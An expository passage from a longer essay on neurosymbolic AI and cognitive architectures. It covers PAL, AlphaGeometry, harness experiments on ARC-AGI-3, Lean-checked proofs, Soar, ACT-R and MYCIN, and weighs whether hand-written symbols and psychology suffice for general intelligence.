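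A network can also write code for an ordinary computer to run. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives the example of Program-Aided Language, or PAL. Suppose a shop has 48 cups, sells a third of them and then buys five boxes of 12. PAL's language model only has to turn the story into a line of Python, 48 − 48/3 + 5 × 12, and the computer does the arithmetic to get 92 cups.

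PAL's designers, Luyu Gao and colleagues, tested the model without a computer to run its code. When the model had to work out the code's result itself, its score on a set of school arithmetic problems fell from 72% to about 23%. The same model scored about 66% when it reasoned in plain words and wrote no code, so running the code added about six points over the best alternative on these problems. The gain was much larger when the problems contained large numbers.

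Some methods build the rules into training. A logic tensor network gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If the rule is that every cat is an animal, a network that rates a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.6 for "animal" partly breaks it, and training adjusts the connections to reduce the conflict. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network trained this way may still break the rules afterwards. These methods therefore give up some of the exactness that was the reason for adding symbols.

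Finally, a symbolic program can produce the examples a network learns from. AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's program for olympiad geometry, trains its network this way and also uses symbols to solve the problems.

### How AlphaGeometry works

AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies rules of geometry that people wrote, such as "if two triangles have matching side lengths, they have matching angles", until it finds nothing new. It is reliable, but it can only reason about points that are already in the diagram. Many olympiad problems become solvable only after someone adds a point or a line, and there are endlessly many to choose from. The language model suggests which to add.

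The developers trained the language model without any human proofs:

1. A program generated nearly a billion random diagrams.
2. The engine worked out as many facts as it could about each one.
3. For each fact, the program traced back through the proof to find which parts of the diagram the proof had used.
4. If the proof used a point that was not needed to state the fact, the program marked this point as one that a solver would have to add.
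5. The language model learned from the resulting 100 million or so proofs, of which about 9 million needed an added point.

A simple problem shows how the two parts work together. Suppose the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB equals AC, and the engine can't deduce anything useful. The language model then adds D, the midpoint of BC. Now the engine can deduce that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, because AB equals AC, BD equals CD, and they share the side AD. The angles at B and C are therefore equal. On harder problems, the two parts take turns until the engine reaches the goal or time runs out.

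Trieu Trinh and colleagues tested the program on 30 olympiad problems from 2000 to 2022, and it solved 25. The previous best program had solved 10, and the average gold medalist would have solved about 26. They also tried other combinations:

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Symbolic engine with hints written by people | 18 |
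| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine and the network both clearly mattered. The engine alone solved more than half as many problems as the two solved together, and adding a network with the right training helped much more than adding hand-written hints. GPT-4's score of zero is weaker evidence that a network needs an engine, because GPT-4 had no special training in geometry.

The result also bears on how a machine can find a new way to describe a problem, a question Newell and Simon left open. Adding the right point to a diagram is a small example, and here the network supplied what symbolic search lacked. But people had still decided what counts as a point, a line or a permitted construction, so AlphaGeometry couldn't have produced a description outside those terms, such as coloring the squares of a chessboard.

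### Fewer examples

Symbols can also reduce the training a network needs. A system by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao answers questions about simple scenes, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A network recognizes the objects, and a symbolic program then works out how they relate.

According to Mao, a network without the symbolic program needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. With the program, 70,000 are enough, and 7,000 still give 92% accuracy. The saving makes sense because the network only has to learn what the objects look like, and doesn't have to learn what "behind" implies from thousands of separate scenes.

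In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a similar energy saving by Timothy Duggan and colleagues, whose hybrid planning system used nearly a hundred times less energy than the purely neural system they compared it with. Marcus adds that the hybrid was built for one purpose, whereas a general system would have to work out for itself what each new task requires.

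Mao's figures are compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson. The pure network also reached 99% once it had enough data, and Sutton never denied that built-in knowledge helps at first. Needing less data matters most where large amounts will never exist, such as in learning how one company does its accounts. It would matter a great deal for general intelligence if the symbolic part could cover any subject, but in Mao's experiment that part covered only the relations between objects in a scene.

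### Rules that people write

Marcus now says that events have proved him right. Part of the dispute arises because people call very different systems symbolic. In some systems, people wrote the rules. In others, a neural network uses a tool that people made, such as a programming language, or invents its own notation. The original claim, that cognitive science and symbolic AI are enough, is about rules and knowledge that people write.

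Sutton told Nature, in an article that first appeared there in November 2025 and later in Scientific American, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Backpropagation relies on small adjustments that make the answer slightly better or worse. For example, a network can become a little more confident that a picture shows a cat. Rules are difficult to combine with this method because a rule either applies or it doesn't. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* also notes that relations such as implication do not fit easily into the continuous numbers that networks use.

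AlphaGeometry avoids this problem by training the network separately and then connecting it to the engine. LeCun's objection therefore has some force against training both parts as a single system, but it doesn't rule out all hybrids. Sutton's objection is harder to test because it is about which methods will work best in the long run.

Marcus's most surprising example is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. It combines a language model with a harness, ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a control loop. After the harness's source code leaked, Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* described a 3,167-line section that is largely one set of if-then instructions, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He argued that Anthropic had turned to classical AI because it could not trust a network to match patterns exactly, and that John McCarthy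 and Herbert Simon would have recognized the method at once.

They would have, but so would any programmer, because ordinary software, such as a program for an online shop, also uses if-then instructions. Counting every such instruction as symbolic AI would make Marcus's claim true by definition. In the expert programs that Simon's generation had in mind, the rules contained the knowledge of the subject. Nothing in Marcus's description suggests that the 486 branches contain Claude's knowledge of how to program, which the network learned from examples. Belle and Marcus are more careful in a footnote, where they call it debatable whether connecting a Python interpreter makes a system neurosymbolic in the same way as connecting a logic solver does.

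Removing the rules and measuring how much performance drops would be more informative, but Marcus gives no such measurement for Claude Code. One small example of such a test comes from a 2026 contest run by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles. A winning entry surrounded a language model with a program that generated several possible moves, scored them and chose between them. ARC Prize reports that the entry's best run had all these steps switched off. Sutton would predict this result, though it comes from only one entry in one contest.

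Hand-written rules do best in AlphaGeometry and in Mao's experiment. Those results support classical AI, but they give cognitive science much less support. AlphaGeometry's rules came from mathematics, and writing them didn't require studying how students solve geometry problems.

### Tools that people make and networks use

Networks have solved hard mathematics problems both with and without formal symbols. In 2024 DeepMind's programs needed Lean and a geometry engine to reach silver-medal standard at the olympiad. In July 2025 new models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI overtook those hybrids without formal proof-checking, each solving five of the six problems, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and nobody translated the problems into formal language for them.

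This was evidence against the view that exact reasoning requires a symbolic engine. However, olympiad proofs are only a few pages long, and human judges can check them.

Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read one page every five minutes, forty hours a week, would need about ten years to finish. Alpöge instead released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code.

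The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code compiles without errors and proves exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran similar checks with the same result, and later checked a version with only about 76,000 lines.

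Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but credits much of it to symbolic tools and to Alpöge, who guided the work for months. Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that at least hundreds of people had built over several years. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory in chess, which was impressive but did not lead to much else.

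He is right about Mathlib, which may be the best recent example of knowledge that people wrote down in symbols and that later proved valuable. Mathlib has an advantage that common sense lacks, since mathematicians had already defined their terms exactly. His point about checking is also strong. A computer can confirm a proof, but it can't confirm a medical diagnosis or a business plan in the same way, so this kind of success may not spread easily to other work.

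The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that people also use for writing, programming and much else. Alpöge also did not direct every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Torres also mentions 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released that October, most of which came from a single prompt.

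Lean was plainly essential for trusting the proof, but it is less clear how essential it was for finding it. Testing this would require giving the same model the same time and guidance without Lean, and nobody has reported doing so. An earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, the formula that the hypothesis is about, suggests that Lean can help verify a proof without being essential for finding it. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Claude wrote up its findings as an ordinary paper. Two mathematicians studied the paper while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version, so Lean served mainly to check an argument that already existed.

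Networks are also taking over the work that once made symbolic AI slow. In *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take years. The Lean proof has about eight times as many lines as Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. People designed the language and wrote the library, but a network wrote most of the symbols.

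This is good evidence that symbolic methods are useful to an intelligent machine, as they are to a mathematician. Lean can reject a bad proof in seconds, but a person or another program has to decide what to try next. The evidence doesn't support the claim that symbolic methods, guided by psychology, are enough to build an intelligent machine.

### Symbols that networks invent

The best evidence about symbols that nobody wrote by hand comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports very low early scores for these two leading models, 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what a single action did but failed to turn it into a general rule.

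Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had GPT-5.5 write its theory of each game as a Python program. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes code that predicts what each action will do.
2. A checking program compares the predictions with everything seen so far, and the model corrects its code.
3. The model simplifies the code by replacing special cases with general rules.
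4. It looks for a plan by trying out actions inside its own program, which costs nothing.
5. It carries out the plan in the real game and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

Rodionov supplied the checking program and the empty templates, but no rules for any game. GPT-5.5 completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. The program GPT-5.5 wrote is symbolic in every sense Newell and Simon required, because people can read it, it stands for things in the game, and the model uses it to decide what to do.

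GPT-6 Astra went further and developed a shorthand that no programmer had given it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes notes such as "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two colored mechanisms in order, and "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user gleem quotes Marcus as calling it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product makes and uses symbolic models of a world. Marcus described his view as very tentative and said the key question was how robust the ability is, since games with fixed rules are much simpler than open-ended tasks in the real world.

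Several teams have changed the harness while keeping the model the same, which helps to show how much the symbols contribute.

| Model | Score with a basic harness | What the new harness added | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Python model of the game, checks and planning | 58.12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Memory of its own reasoning, summaries of long histories | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Control loop, saved history, tools for files and commands | 99.95% |
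| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Memory of its own reasoning, summaries of long histories | 98.6% |

The gain for GPT-5.5 may not come from symbols alone, because the two scores come from different sets of games and Rodionov's files also gave the model a memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a large gain from memory alone. The basic harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping that reasoning and summarizing old moves nearly tripled the score, without a code interpreter or any symbolic solver. The Opus 5 result, from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, used both tools and memory, so their effects can't be separated.

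Astra's gain came from the same kind of change as Sol's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even at its lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score with the basic harness. The new harness added a better memory but contained no hand-written rules about the games, so it is far from what Marcus means by symbolic AI.

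Astra's notes give some support to Newell and Simon's hypothesis. The network created useful symbols for these games even though no one had supplied any, which is what one would expect if intelligent behavior depends on symbols. The notes also weaken the case for the classical route, in which psychologists discover the symbols and programmers write them down, because these symbols came from training and experience. Mao hopes that systems will go further and invent concepts people have never thought of.

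It is still uncertain how much Astra depends on its symbols. With the basic harness, it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and scored 62.7%. With the other harness, it also kept its private reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, and scored 98.6% at the same setting. The extra 36 points may have come from more symbols of the same kind or from something very different.

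## Can a theory of the mind be turned into a general program?

GPT-6 Astra made up its own notation while it played, whereas people who build cognitive architectures first write a program for the fixed parts of a mind, such as its memories and its way of making decisions, and then add the knowledge each task needs. In 1973 Allen Newell argued that psychologists would never understand the mind by running one clever experiment after another, and that they needed a theory of the whole. A cognitive architecture is such a theory in a form that a computer can run, and building one is the most direct test of the claim that cognitive science and symbolic AI are enough to reach general intelligence.

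Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the early 1980s. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* describes its aim as general intelligence, including the ability to work on "the full range of tasks". The psychologist John Anderson created ACT-R, which researchers use mostly to model how people behave in experiments.

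### How Soar builds a tower

Soar's knowledge of how to act consists of production rules, which are "if this holds, do that" instructions. A rule fires when its condition matches the contents of working memory, which holds the program's current description of the situation. The Soar manual explains the program with a toy task. Blocks A, B and C stand on a table, and the program must build a tower with A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time.

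Soar starts by proposing moves, called operators. Each block can go on top of either of the other two, so the rules propose six moves. Other rules then express preferences, for example that one move is better than another, and a fixed procedure uses these to choose. The program applies the chosen move by updating working memory. If B goes onto C, B is no longer on the table and C no longer has a clear top. The cycle then begins again from the new situation.

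The manual's program treats all six moves as equally good and picks one at random. If the programmer leaves that instruction out, Soar has six proposals and no way to choose between them, which it treats as an impasse. An impasse also occurs if no rule proposes a move, or if Soar has chosen a move but has no rule for carrying it out.

Soar responds by opening a subgoal to decide between the six moves. It works on the subgoal in a separate part of working memory, using the same cycle of proposing, choosing and applying. If the programmer has supplied rules about what each move does, Soar can simulate the moves. Moving B onto C first finishes the tower in two moves. Starting with B onto A takes three, and any other start takes four. The subgoal therefore produces a preference for moving B onto C, and Soar makes that move on the real tower.

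Soar also stores the solution as a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces its reasoning backward to find which facts about the original situation mattered, and these become the rule's conditions. Here the rule would be roughly that if the goal is a tower of x on y on z, and all three blocks are clear and on the table, then moving y onto z is best. The next time Soar faces the same choice, even with differently named blocks, the rule fires and there is no impasse. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented this as a general learning mechanism. The General Problem Solver had also set subgoals, but Soar can set one for any gap in its knowledge and store the solution.

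This is an elegant account of how slow thinking turns into habit. In the tower example, however, the new rule only saves work, because it already followed from the rules about what moves do. The programmer also chose to describe the world in terms of blocks, tops and tables. As the manual points out, Soar would run just as well if the programmer called the blocks "chandeliers". Newell and Simon had left open how a machine could find a new way to describe a problem, and Soar's cycle does not answer that question.

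### How ACT-R predicts memory

Soar's working memory can contain any number of facts. ACT-R allows much less. As Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains, its working memory is a fixed set of buffers, each with room for one item, such as the current goal or a fact the program has just recalled. Only one rule fires at a time, and each firing represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought. Everything else has to come from long-term memory, so the theory needs to say how easily an item comes to mind. ACT-R gives each item a base-level activation, B:

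B = ln(sum of t^−d)

Here t is the time since each past use of the item, and d, usually 0.5, sets how quickly the effect of a use fades. Suppose someone building the tower thought of the fact "C goes at the bottom" 4 seconds ago and 16 seconds ago. Then

B = ln(4^−0.5 + 16^−0.5) = ln(0.5 + 0.25) = ln(0.75) ≈ −0.29

Only the comparison with other values of B matters, so the negative sign has no special meaning. If the person now talks to a friend for a minute, the two uses will be 64 and 76 seconds old. The sum will fall to about 0.24, and B to −1.43. In the standard version of ACT-R, the time needed to recall a fact is proportional to e^−B, so recalling this one would take about three times as long. If B falls too low, the person will probably fail to recall the fact.

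The equation predicts how quickly and how reliably people remember things in experiments. Practice helps most at first, and forgetting slows over time. Modelers usually leave d at 0.5, but they often adjust other numbers, such as the level below which recall fails, to suit the experiment. As with the General Problem Solver, a close fit to one task is therefore weaker evidence than the equation's success across many tasks.

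The equation is also useful to engineers, because a fact that a program has used often and recently is likely to be relevant again. Soar's developers borrowed it for retrieving facts from long-term memory, along with a second ACT-R idea, that thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) gives an example in which the two ideas help a program find the right meaning of "bank". The program retrieves the financial meaning if it has just been dealing with money, and the edge of a river if it has been dealing with rivers. Psychology supplied a method that works in a machine, and nobody had to find out how neurons do it.

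But copying people closely can also make a program less practical. ACT-R's small buffers help it reproduce human limits, yet Laird notes that people who use it for real-world applications often add special buffers for the task. Soar's larger working memory makes it easier to build capable programs but harder to model human short-term memory. A designer who wants both a good theory of people and a good engineering tool has to compromise on one of them.

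### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom compared Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture called Sigma, and found that they had much the same layout. They called this shared layout the Common Model of Cognition. It has five main parts:

- perception, which reports what is happening outside
- working memory, which contains the current situation and goals
- declarative memory, for facts and experiences
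- procedural memory, for knowing how to act
- motor control, which carries out actions

Procedural memory runs the cycle by responding to what is in working memory. In the model, planning and language are long sequences of the same small steps, with no separate part for either. Soar similarly planned its tower by running its ordinary cycle inside a subgoal.

Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested this layout in 2021 with brain scans of 200 people doing seven tasks. They matched each part of the model to a brain region and checked whether activity in one region influenced activity in another along the routes the model predicts. The Common Model fit the data better than six other proposed layouts. In *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition*, Ororbia and Kelly (2021) accept the result as support for the model's parts and the connections between them.

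The test supports the idea that psychologists can discover a lot about the mind's organization before anyone understands the brain's circuits, although the architects also used some neuroscience. It gives much less support to symbolic AI, because brain scans of this kind show which large regions affect one another but not whether they exchange symbols. Ororbia and Kelly proposed building the same five parts entirely from neural networks and a related kind of memory that stores concepts as long lists of numbers.

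Most of the work would also remain even if the layout were correct. A Soar program that can only stack three blocks has the same five parts as one that flies a simulated plane, and neither is nearly as capable as the people who were scanned.

### Pilots, algebra students and robots

Soar had its largest practical success in military training. In 1997, Soar programs flew simulated American airplanes and helicopters in a 48-hour exercise that also involved active-duty personnel. The programs kept track of a changing situation, made new plans in flight, and coordinated with one another and with people. These abilities are difficult to combine, and most AI programs of the time had only one of them. But programmers had to supply the knowledge of how to fly a mission, and the programs could not use it to do a different job. People have built more than a hundred other systems in Soar, most of them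 for puzzles and toy tasks.

ACT-R's best-known product is Cognitive Tutor, a program that teaches school algebra. It contains production rules for the steps a good student takes, and others for common mistakes, such as turning 2(x + 3) into 2x + 3. The program matches each line of a student's work to these rules to identify what the student has not yet learned. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, tested the algebra course in 147 schools across seven states and published the results in 2014. It found no effect in the first year, but in the second year, high schools with the course did better, by enough to move an average student up about eight percentile points. The course also included a textbook and its own teaching methods, so the software may not account for all of the improvement.

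This is good evidence that ACT-R captures something true about learning algebra, and it may be the most useful thing the field has produced. It is much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because people wrote the rules the tutor uses to teach algebra, and the tutor cannot go on to learn chemistry.

*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) covers 84 architectures and more than 900 practical projects. From an estimated total of around 300 architectures, it selected ones that researchers had built and applied to something. Forty-nine were still active. Only a few, including Soar and ACT-R, openly aimed at general intelligence. Others had narrow purposes, such as inspecting surfaces or composing music.

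Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that publications often don't make clear whether an ability comes from the architecture or was built for one application. Rosie, a Soar program that learns tasks from a human instructor, can perceive objects with physical sensors, but Soar itself has no real system for this. The reviewers could not separate the two cases reliably, so they counted every ability that any program had shown. A list of everything Soar programs have done makes Soar look more general than it is, because a new program starts with only some of those abilities.

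They also report that interest in purely symbolic architectures was strongest from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and that most new designs after 2000 were hybrids that combined symbols with other methods. Many of the people who tried hardest to build a mind out of symbols evidently decided that they needed other methods too.

### Why none of them became general

The architectures did not fail for lack of speed or storage. Laird reports that Soar programs have stored tens of millions of rules, facts and memories of past events while still reacting in real time. Soar programs have also controlled more than 20 kinds of real robots, and some programs have run for 30 days without a break.

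After four decades of work on Soar, Laird rated it on 15 abilities that a humanlike mind should have. "Yes" means Soar programs have the ability to a significant extent, and "partial" means some have shown aspects of it.

| Rating | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Yes (8) | Responding flexibly to the surroundings; pursuing goals; acting in real time; coping with a rich environment; reasoning with symbols; reasoning with images and space; using many kinds of knowledge; thinking about the past and future |
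| Partial (5) | Language; learning from experience; acting independently within a community; reasoning about its own reasoning; emotion |
| No (2) | A sense of self; common sense |

Laird, who has spent his career on the program, says that an optimist would see this as well past halfway, but admits that "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". He also warns that the scores may be too high, because researchers tend to show an ability on a few tasks and then assume that it will work on all of them. He writes that many of the eight would be only "partial" by a harsher standard.

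The builders' usual explanation is that the architecture is largely right but has too little knowledge. Laird assumes for now that creativity and the use of analogies will come from adding knowledge, without new machinery. No Soar program starts out with a large body of common sense, because nobody has put one in. Laird also leaves open the possibility that Soar's memories can't represent common sense properly or that its learning methods can't acquire it.

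Lieto (2015), in *Some Epistemological Problems with the Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures*, agrees that knowledge is the problem, and describes the architectures as "general structures without a general content". But he thinks the lack of content also undermines the evidence for the structures. If a program has only the facts it needs for one experiment, it never has to find the relevant fact among millions of irrelevant ones, as people routinely do. A test of that program therefore shows little about whether its memory works like human memory.

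One apparent remedy for a program's narrow knowledge is to add a large store of facts, and Cyc is the most famous attempt to write one. Lieto describes a smaller effort in which researchers connected ACT-R to dictionaries and other databases of meanings so that it could recognize events in surveillance video. They included only the knowledge about events that this job required, so the system's knowledge was still narrow. Lieto adds that such databases mostly define concepts by strict conditions, the same weakness that Wang saw in early AI programs.

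Other critics blame the architectures. Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that these designs have too many separate modules, lack a deep theory of learning, and haven't shown enough commercial promise for wide use. Voss runs a company with a rival design, so he is not a neutral judge, but his complaint about learning matches Laird's own rating. Soar programs don't learn new tasks from nothing. Rosie can learn from instruction because its programmers first gave it a lot of knowledge about language and tasks.

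The builders' explanation is plausible but too easy to defend. Whenever a program fails, its designers can say it needed more knowledge, and for decades nobody could supply enough to test that claim.

### Asking a language model

Language models have changed this, because they contain a great deal of common knowledge. If Soar lacked only knowledge, connecting it to a language model should make it much more general.

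*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects Soar to a language model in a program that recommends movies and local businesses. Soar makes the decisions and queries the language model when it reaches an impasse. In one example, Soar cannot choose between several films, and the language model suggests *Blade Runner 2049*, a cyberpunk film, because the user likes that genre. A converter turns this explanation into conditions and an action, and chunking stores them as a new rule, so Soar can handle similar cases without another query. Hu and colleagues report that the program made more accurate recommendations than the systems they compared it with.

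It is a clever use of the impasse, and people can read the resulting rules. But the example also shows that the translation can lose a lot. The stored rule is only to select a film whose genre the user likes. If two of the films were cyberpunk, the rule would propose both and Soar would reach another impasse, while the language model could compare their plots or directors.

Other researchers use language models to write Soar's rules in the first place, which has always been slow work for experts. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, tested this on water-jug puzzles. A typical one asks for exactly 1 liter of water, using only a 5-liter jug and a 3-liter jug. The process is as follows:

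1. A language model reads a description of the puzzle and writes rules for it.
2. Soar runs the rules.
3. A second language model studies what happened and suggests improvements.
4. The first model tries again, and the best rules go into a library for later use.

More than 86% of attempts produced working rules. On average, the best rules solved the puzzles in about twice the minimum number of steps, while the comparison methods needed a thousand times as many steps as those rules. However, the library already contained standard solutions from Soar's website, including some for the water-jug puzzle. The experiment therefore shows that language models can write and improve Soar rules, but not that they can do this for an unfamiliar problem.

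*NL2CA* (2025) describes a similar method, tested in driving simulations, that turns people's accounts of their own experience into production rules. The method updates Newell and Simon's work with people thinking aloud and has the same weakness, but a language model writes the rules instead of a psychologist.

Translating between architectures has also proved harder than their common layout might suggest. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate a simple counting program between ACT-R and Soar, six times in each direction. About 70% of the first versions had syntax errors, though all of them worked after people helped correct them. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But some of the difficulty comes from differences between the architectures.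 For example, Soar opens subgoals automatically, while ACT-R needs extra rules to do so.

The most ambitious plan is for Soar to run a robot chef. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes using a language model to translate what people say and to supply common sense. Soar would keep track of where things are in the particular kitchen, plan the work and check the language model's suggestions against its stored knowledge. General knowledge about knives is not enough to find "the knife" when someone means the one they used a minute ago. The division of labor seems sensible, but so far Lindes and Skiker have tried only small experiments with the language part.

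None of these projects has produced a general program. They are too small to refute the builders' explanation, and some tested knowledge on only one kind of puzzle. But they do raise the question of whether Soar is needed. If a language model provides the common sense, understands the language and even writes the rules, Soar contributes mainly memory, checking and a control loop, which a harness can also provide without production rules.

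Some developers have already drawn this conclusion. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) criticizes fixed production rules as hard to scale and adapt. It proposes a design for language agents with parts for planning, reflecting and "dreaming", which developers can add, remove or replace. The design still copies what a mind does, but without using the kind of program that Newell thought a mind was.

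### Old mechanisms in new agents

A language agent is a language model that can take actions through a harness. Agents now have memories, planners and ways of recovering from mistakes, which makes them sound very much like cognitive architectures. To see how deep the resemblance goes, Fan and Lan (July 2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with eight general systems for running agents and 42 specialized ones. They compared what information each mechanism uses, what triggers it, what it changes and whether the results affect later behavior, and did not count a shared word such as "memory" as a match.

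Suppose a language agent tries to move a block in the tower and the command fails. One existing program would identify the type of error and look up a remedy. Another could rewind to the moment before the mistake and try a different branch, and a third would learn from the failure and act differently next time. When Soar reaches an impasse, it does all three jobs in one connected process. It identifies what kind of knowledge is missing, works on the problem without disturbing the real tower, and stores the answer with the conditions under which it applies. Fan and Lan found no language agent that combines all these steps.

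They found five such gaps in total:

| What the older architectures did | What language agents already do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R ties recall to past use, and the choice of action to its expected value | Learn what to store, retrieve and discard | A single rule connecting a memory's strength, the time needed to recall it and its value for action |
| Soar turns an impasse into a subgoal and then into a rule | Diagnose errors, try other branches and learn from failures | All of these steps in one process |
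| LIDA, another architecture, makes ideas compete for limited attention | Select some information and share it with every part of the system | Learning from the results which information to select |
| "Belief-desire-intention" programs keep to a plan until there is a good reason to drop it | Keep explicit goals and revise plans | General rules for when to continue, pause or give up |
| EPIC models limited time and attention, and Sigma keeps track of uncertainty | Ask for help when unsure and ration computing power | One measure of uncertainty that guides the whole system and can interrupt it |

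A sixth gap closed while they were working on the list. They had thought that no agent could choose between learned skills, check each step, repair small failures and return to full planning when repairs didn't work, but then found that a program called GraSP already did all of this.

A few projects explicitly built on older architectures, but many of the resemblances arose without any sign of borrowing. In those cases, engineers seem to have met the same problem and found a similar solution. Whether or not its designers know about Soar, any agent that works for hours needs to decide what to remember and what to do when it gets stuck.

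This independent convergence suggests that researchers such as Newell and Anderson had identified problems that any general agent has to solve. It gives less support to the claim that cognitive science is the way to build one, because if engineers can find the same mechanisms by fixing faults in their own systems, they may not need psychologists to find them first. The language model also supplies most of the knowledge and skill, which the older architectures never acquired.

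The comparison is provisional because one person assigned the scores and nobody has yet checked them independently. Fan and Lan also searched for counterparts to mechanisms they already knew from the older architectures, so their results can't show how much of a modern agent has no precedent in them.

They leave open whether filling the five gaps would make agents better, and propose to test this by giving the same language model the same tools and budget, with and without each missing mechanism. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 with a better memory, which suggests such experiments are worthwhile. However, OpenAI's engineers developed that memory, and it was not obviously based on ACT-R's equation.

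## Can common knowledge be written down by hand?

The people who built Soar and similar programs mostly blamed the programs' limits on missing knowledge. Since the 1970s, other researchers had been trying to supply knowledge directly, by asking people what they knew and typing it in as rules. They began with narrow subjects such as blood infections. Later the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to do the same for all of common sense.

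### From a headache to a prescription

An expert system is a program that gives advice in one specialty by applying rules that its programmers got from specialists. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, prints several of its rules in English. One of them, slightly shortened, is:

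*If the drug under consideration is cephalothin, clindamycin, erythromycin, lincomycin or vancomycin, and the patient has meningitis, then the drug is definitely unsuitable.*

MYCIN worked backward from the question it had to answer. To recommend a drug it needed a diagnosis, so it looked for rules that could establish one and prompted the doctor for the facts those rules required. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, the doctor answers yes to questions about persistent headaches and signs such as a stiff neck, and the program links the spinal fluid cultures to meningitis.

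If laboratory tests then identify the germ as the gut bacterium *Bacteroides*, another rule lists five drugs, each with a number for how strongly MYCIN recommends it. Clindamycin and chloramphenicol both get 0.99, erythromycin gets 0.57, and the other two get less than 0.3. The meningitis rule removes clindamycin and erythromycin from the list, which leaves chloramphenicol as the first choice. The program would still have to check for allergies and work out a dose.

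Many of the rules are less definite. If a germ is rod-shaped, grows in air and does not hold a standard purple stain, MYCIN concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that it belongs to a particular family of bacteria. The program multiplies this number by the certainty of the weakest condition. If the laboratory is only 0.7 sure about the shape, the conclusion's certainty is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a second rule supports the same conclusion at 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.56 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.78, so further supporting evidence can raise the certainty but never above 1.

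Doctors could ask MYCIN to justify its advice, and it would show them the rules it had used. But the meningitis rule leaves out the medical reason, which is that these drugs pass poorly from the blood into the fluid around the brain. If a new drug had the same weakness, MYCIN could not work out that the rule should cover it, so someone would have to add the drug's name.

### MYCIN against the doctors

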